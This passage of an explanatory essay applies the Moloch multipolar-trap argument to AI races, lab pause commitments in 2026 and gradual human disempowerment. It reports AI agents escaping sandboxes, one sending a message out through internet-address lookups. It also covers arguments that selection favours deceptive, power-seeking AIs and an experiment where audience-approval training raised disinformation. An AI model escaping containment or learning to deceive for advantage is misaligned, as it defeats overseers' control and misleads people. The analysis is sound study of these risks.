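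Bostrom reaches a similar remedy more cautiously. Preventing every dangerous variant from arising might require a society in which nobody experiments or changes, and some people alive today would already gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. He would rather change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that stay conscious. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, and might drop the policy as soon as it foresaw this. Only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could maintain the policy. Bostrom says this could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. He concedes that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

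Hanson answered Alexander directly in the early 2020s, after the philosopher Agnes Callard asked him to comment on the essay. He found no proof in it that competition will take away everything people value. Competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and creatures with brains for at least half a billion. Hanson judges that the lives of those creatures, and of the hundred billion or so humans who have lived, have on average been worth living.

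He accepts that values will keep changing. If his descendants communicated by text instead of speech, they might lose interest in music and enjoy other arts, and he would not risk everything to prevent that. He sees the ruling AI as the greater danger. Nobody knows how to make one that can be trusted, and any single global system might decay, destroy itself or stop people from settling distant stars, with no competitor to replace it. For ordinary traps, he recommends small trials of new arrangements, which others can adopt if they work.

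The long record is less reassuring than it looks. Bostrom points out that even if life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before intelligent observers evolved, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success. Also, no animal in that half billion years could copy its mind or delete its wishes. Hanson's music example is much milder than his forecast that people will come to value reproduction directly and in the abstract.

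But besides doubting Hanson, Alexander has to think that one AI with unlimited power is more likely to preserve human values than a crowd of competitors, and his essay offers no method for building an AI that would preserve them. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably do require limits on locust-like agents, but the prospect frightens him. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

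By September 2024 Hanson was worried that selection on cultures had become too weak. Looking back at his essay on the dream time, he wrote that he had noticed the fall in cultural variety and selection, but had missed how fast cultures now change from within and had thought little about how painful it might be to bring the pressure back. A rich world with few separate cultures can keep a harmful habit for a long time before anything corrects it. Alexander's castaways might have the same problem. After enough generations of plenty, they could lose their skill at finding food as well as their taste for cannibalism before the new island fills up.

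### Values that competition produces

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a talk in San Diego in December 2025 that competition created human values. He begins with plankton, which compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. A great variety of plankton survives, although Alexander's reasoning implies that one super-plankton should have replaced all the others. When one species does very well, others gain by evolving to counter it, which shrinks its advantage, a process biologists call frequency-dependent selection. The plankton example is only a partial answer to Alexander, because he fears the loss of things worth caring about, and Millidge grants that plankton presumably have no values.

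Millidge argues that affection and friendship help animals cooperate, anger makes them punish cheats, and play and curiosity lead them to explore. He says groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight alone. He gives little credit to slack, the spare resources that let creatures stray from what works best. He thinks those that stray mostly end up less fit and rather strange, in ways nobody would value.

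Competition produces such values only under certain conditions, which Millidge lists as roughly equal power, gains from working together, some way to stop cheating, memory of who did what, good communication and limited computing power. AIs might meet several of these better than people do, since they could remember everything and perhaps read one another's minds. The last condition is harder for them to meet. On Millidge's account, a rule such as "do not steal" saves people from working out each time whether they would gain from a theft. An AI that could work this out every time would not need the rule.

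The calculation can be simple. Suppose two players meet repeatedly. Each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. Anyone who cheats once never gets cooperation again. If *w* is the chance of another round, steady cooperation earns an average of 3/(1 − *w*) points, and cheating from the start earns 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation earns at least as much when *w* is 1/2 or more. An AI that cared only about points would cooperate reliably while another meeting was likely and cheat once it was not, whereas a friend might stay loyal even at the last meeting. Millidge acknowledges this problem and says that AIs like this could still build something recognizable as a civilization, but would not have values in the moral philosopher's sense.

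People living among far more capable AIs would also struggle to meet the condition of roughly equal power. Carlsmith doubts that incentives to cooperate make anyone kind to the weak. Millidge hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people take part in an AI society, and that AIs with broadly decent values will band together against the rest. Without such interfaces, people will depend on those AIs valuing them for their own sake, because an AI that cooperates only for strategic reasons would have little to gain from them.

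## How the argument is used about AI races

Writers on AI use the rats' story to give two warnings. In the first, AI companies give up caution as the rats gave up art, because a company that stops to test its models falls behind one that doesn't. In the second, firms and governments that hand their work to AI beat those that keep people in charge, until human concerns count for very little. Either could come true without the other, since the handover could go ahead even if every developer were careful, and a reckless race could end in disaster before anyone had handed over much.

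The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe two ways caution can disappear in a technology race. Countries that take shortcuts on safety may grow faster and end up with most of the power, though nobody has changed their mind, which is selection, as on the rats' island. Or careful countries may lower their own standards to keep up, as Malthus's islanders did when food ran short. A country that has lowered its standards can raise them again once the pressure eases, but one that has lost its power may never regain it.

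MacAskill and Moorhouse call the handover "value erosion", a term they credit to unpublished 2019 notes by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. They write that competition has mostly been good for people so far because it makes products cheaper and favours useful ideas. They worry that this could reverse once governments, cultures and economies can function without human participation.

### Developers as rats

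In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 50,000 people signed it in under two months. In April the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, blamed the AI race on Moloch in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

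For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and one "disagreed with almost every line". Only Tegmark mentioned Moloch by name, but others described the same trap. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies didn't trust one another to stop. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would at least help companies that wanted to be cautious justify it. The sample is small, and everyone in it had signed the letter, so it can't show what AI researchers in general believed.

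Developers differ from rats in ways that should make a truce easier. Only a few companies can train the most capable models. They know one another, they can negotiate, and governments can regulate them. Companies also don't reproduce, so one that spends more than its rivals on safety might stay a little behind them year after year, rather than shrink every generation as a sect of careful rats does.

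A developer's handicap would compound only if the ground it lost this year also slowed its progress next year. That could happen if AI helps to build better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example of economies whose growth rate keeps rising, with size e^(t²) at time *t*. A country that is one unit of time ahead is e^(2t + 1) times as large as its follower, or about 20 times at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would never change. So a short pause might set a developer back very little or a great deal, depending on which kind of growth applies.

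The consultant Ali Dasdan thinks the trap is close to inescapable. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and finds AI harder to control in every respect. For example, military and civilian uses are hard to separate, and outsiders can't easily check whether anyone is keeping a promise. Dasdan's test case is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons. But two armies at war are a poor guide to how companies that still talk to each other will behave. Dasdan also cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that small groups can protect a shared resource if they have clear boundaries, ways to monitor one another and penalties that grow with the offence. AI developers are a small group, but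 it is less clear that they meet the other conditions.

Dasdan's argument holds only if racing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do. Suppose that two developers each score 3 points if both pause and 1 if both race, and that a developer who pauses alone scores 0. If racing alone scores 4, because the racer takes the whole market, then racing is always better and only enforcement can stop it. But racing alone may score just 2, because the racer also has to live with the dangerous model it builds. A developer who thinks the other will pause with probability *p* then expects 3*p* points from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing, so pausing is better whenever *p* is more than 1/2. With these scores, the developers mainly need a reason to trust each other, which Kuipers thought they lacked.

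### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had committed it to pause training, regardless of what its rivals did, if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The new version dropped that commitment and treated the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic would still delay development if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, which is similar to the argument in Alexander's essay.

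Anthropic weakened a promise, and a company can do that without becoming less careful day to day. But the policy was meant to bind Anthropic exactly when stopping would mean losing ground to competitors.

Six months later, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, did pause some of its training. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra had shown signs of critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic did not join the pause. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic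 had said days earlier that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

The new safeguards soon proved insufficient, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 20 September, an agent in a sealed training environment sent a message out through the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company permanently abandoned that training run, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

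These pauses count against the strong version of the argument. Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", and within nine months OpenAI had paused twice, with no treaty and no guarantee that anyone would follow. But both pauses came after OpenAI's own agents had escaped. A company whose models break into other people's computers can lose customers and end up in court, so OpenAI had partly selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. The rats get no such benefit from making art. It is less clear whether OpenAI would pause for a danger mainly to other people.

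Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks caution can help a company in other ways too. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. Caution attracts recruits a little as a peacock's tail attracts mates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race, when it could set the same example from second place.

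### Did pausing cost OpenAI its place?

OpenAI says that both pauses set it back. In August it described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They had a reason to stress this, since they were arguing for rules that would also bind their rivals.

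There is little sign that the August pause cost OpenAI customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company released Astra less than a month after announcing the pause, and that so many people were using the model that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Its immediate problem was a shortage of computers. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as usual during the September pause.

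The pauses were also short, and not all of OpenAI's rivals were pushing ahead at full speed. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic, after escapes of its own during outside security tests, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would be a much harder test.

Developers also lose more progress by pausing than they used to. The evaluation group METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a developer who stops for two weeks gives up roughly what used to be a month's progress.

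### Agreeing on a limit

By September the developers were openly asking for a way to slow down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman discussed a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting, and Amodei called for coordinated pacing. If they mean it, the developers may be in the version of the game where trust is enough. But a developer who planned to cheat would also praise cooperation, so these statements are weak evidence of sincerity.

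On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. This is very different from Alexander's single gardener. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), they credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But they don't name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules. The groups Ostrom studied had both monitors and penalties.

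They do suggest measuring how well a language model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 10 is about the same uncertainty as choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower scores mean better prediction, and OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

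Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He warned that the proposed measure misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and that developers could game it. A limit on loss alone would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Rats who agreed to compose for an hour a day could get around their truce in the same way, by sleeping an hour less.

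Checking is also awkward because the secrecy that protects a lead makes it hard for rivals to trust one another. Anthropic let METR see internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic proposes letting evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company with much the same access as its own risk teams. Inspectors could then confirm that a developer was keeping its word without telling competitors how its models work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators might one day do something similar, by reading both sides' secrets, reporting only the agreed deal and forgetting everything else.

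### When institutions stop needing people

Even a perfect truce among developers might not stop the handover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas spread only if people pass them on. This gives people some power even where they have no vote. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy.

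AI could remove that power through a series of sensible decisions, without any AI plotting against people or anyone wanting the result. A bank that lets AI approve loans in seconds takes customers from one whose staff need a week, so the slower bank switches too. As wages shrink, the government has less reason to look after workers. Companies with few employees can still lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written news and entertainment can make those laws seem normal. People who lose influence in one area then find it harder to keep it in the others.

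MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an extreme case, a dictator with an army of loyal machines. Even dictators need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert. Loyal machines would free a dictator from that worry.

People in this story could keep their values, though the rats may have lost theirs. They might care about art as much as ever and even have more time for it, while having less and less say over the land, energy and laws they depend on.

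Even an AI adviser truly on the slower bank's side would recommend the switch, because refusing would ruin the bank and save nobody. This weakens the objection that if everyone had such an adviser, the advisers should see the danger coming and help people resist it, much as the strategy-stealing assumption suggests. Advisers would help more if they could arrange agreements among many banks, or persuade voters to tax the new wealth while votes still counted. So the danger depends partly on whether people use their power before they lose it.

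Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more Darwinian version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems can undergo selection without breeding, because developers build many versions, carry over what worked to the next ones, and sell the most successful widely. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to favour systems that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power.

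This kind of selection is closer to farming than to life on the island because people do much of the choosing, but that is only partly reassuring. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to chickens, which farmers have bred to grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s, with no regard for what the birds would want. Muir's hens suggest that the method of choosing also matters a great deal. When buyers pick whichever AI sells the most, it is something like breeding from the best individual layers, which gave Muir aggressive hens.

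### Training models to win an audience

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about honesty. They assume that people in an open market will prefer truthful and reliable AI models, so competition should produce them. An experiment by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University suggests otherwise. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), they trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for the approval of a simulated audience.

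The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model, playing members of the public with different backgrounds, compared rival messages, gave its thoughts and picked a winner. In one method, El and Zou then trained each model on its winning messages. In another, they also trained it to predict what the audience would think. The paper's headline results were:

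| Simulated market | Gain in success | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but dishonesty still increased. The training did not reward lying itself. But if messages that stretch the facts win slightly more often, training on the winning messages teaches a model to stretch the facts, much as artlessness spread among the rats. This is a small multipolar trap, because the gains were over models without this training and would presumably disappear if every seller used it, while the extra deception remained.

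The percentages are relative. A rise of 188.6 per cent means nearly three times as much disinformation, which could be an increase from one post in a hundred to about three, or from thirty to almost ninety.

The simulated audience is a bigger limitation. Language models may believe claims that people would doubt, or doubt claims that people would believe. The simulated customers also never received the product or met the seller again, so they couldn't find out that the pitch was false, return the goods, warn their friends or complain to a regulator. Those are the conditions under which Millidge's repeated game rewards cheating from the start. In real markets, some of these checks work well and others hardly work at all. A buyer soon learns that a kettle leaks, but a voter may never learn that a campaign statement was false.

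MacAskill and Moorhouse could also be right about the assistants people choose for themselves. Someone who wants an honest assistant for their own shopping may still use a persuasive one to sell their car.
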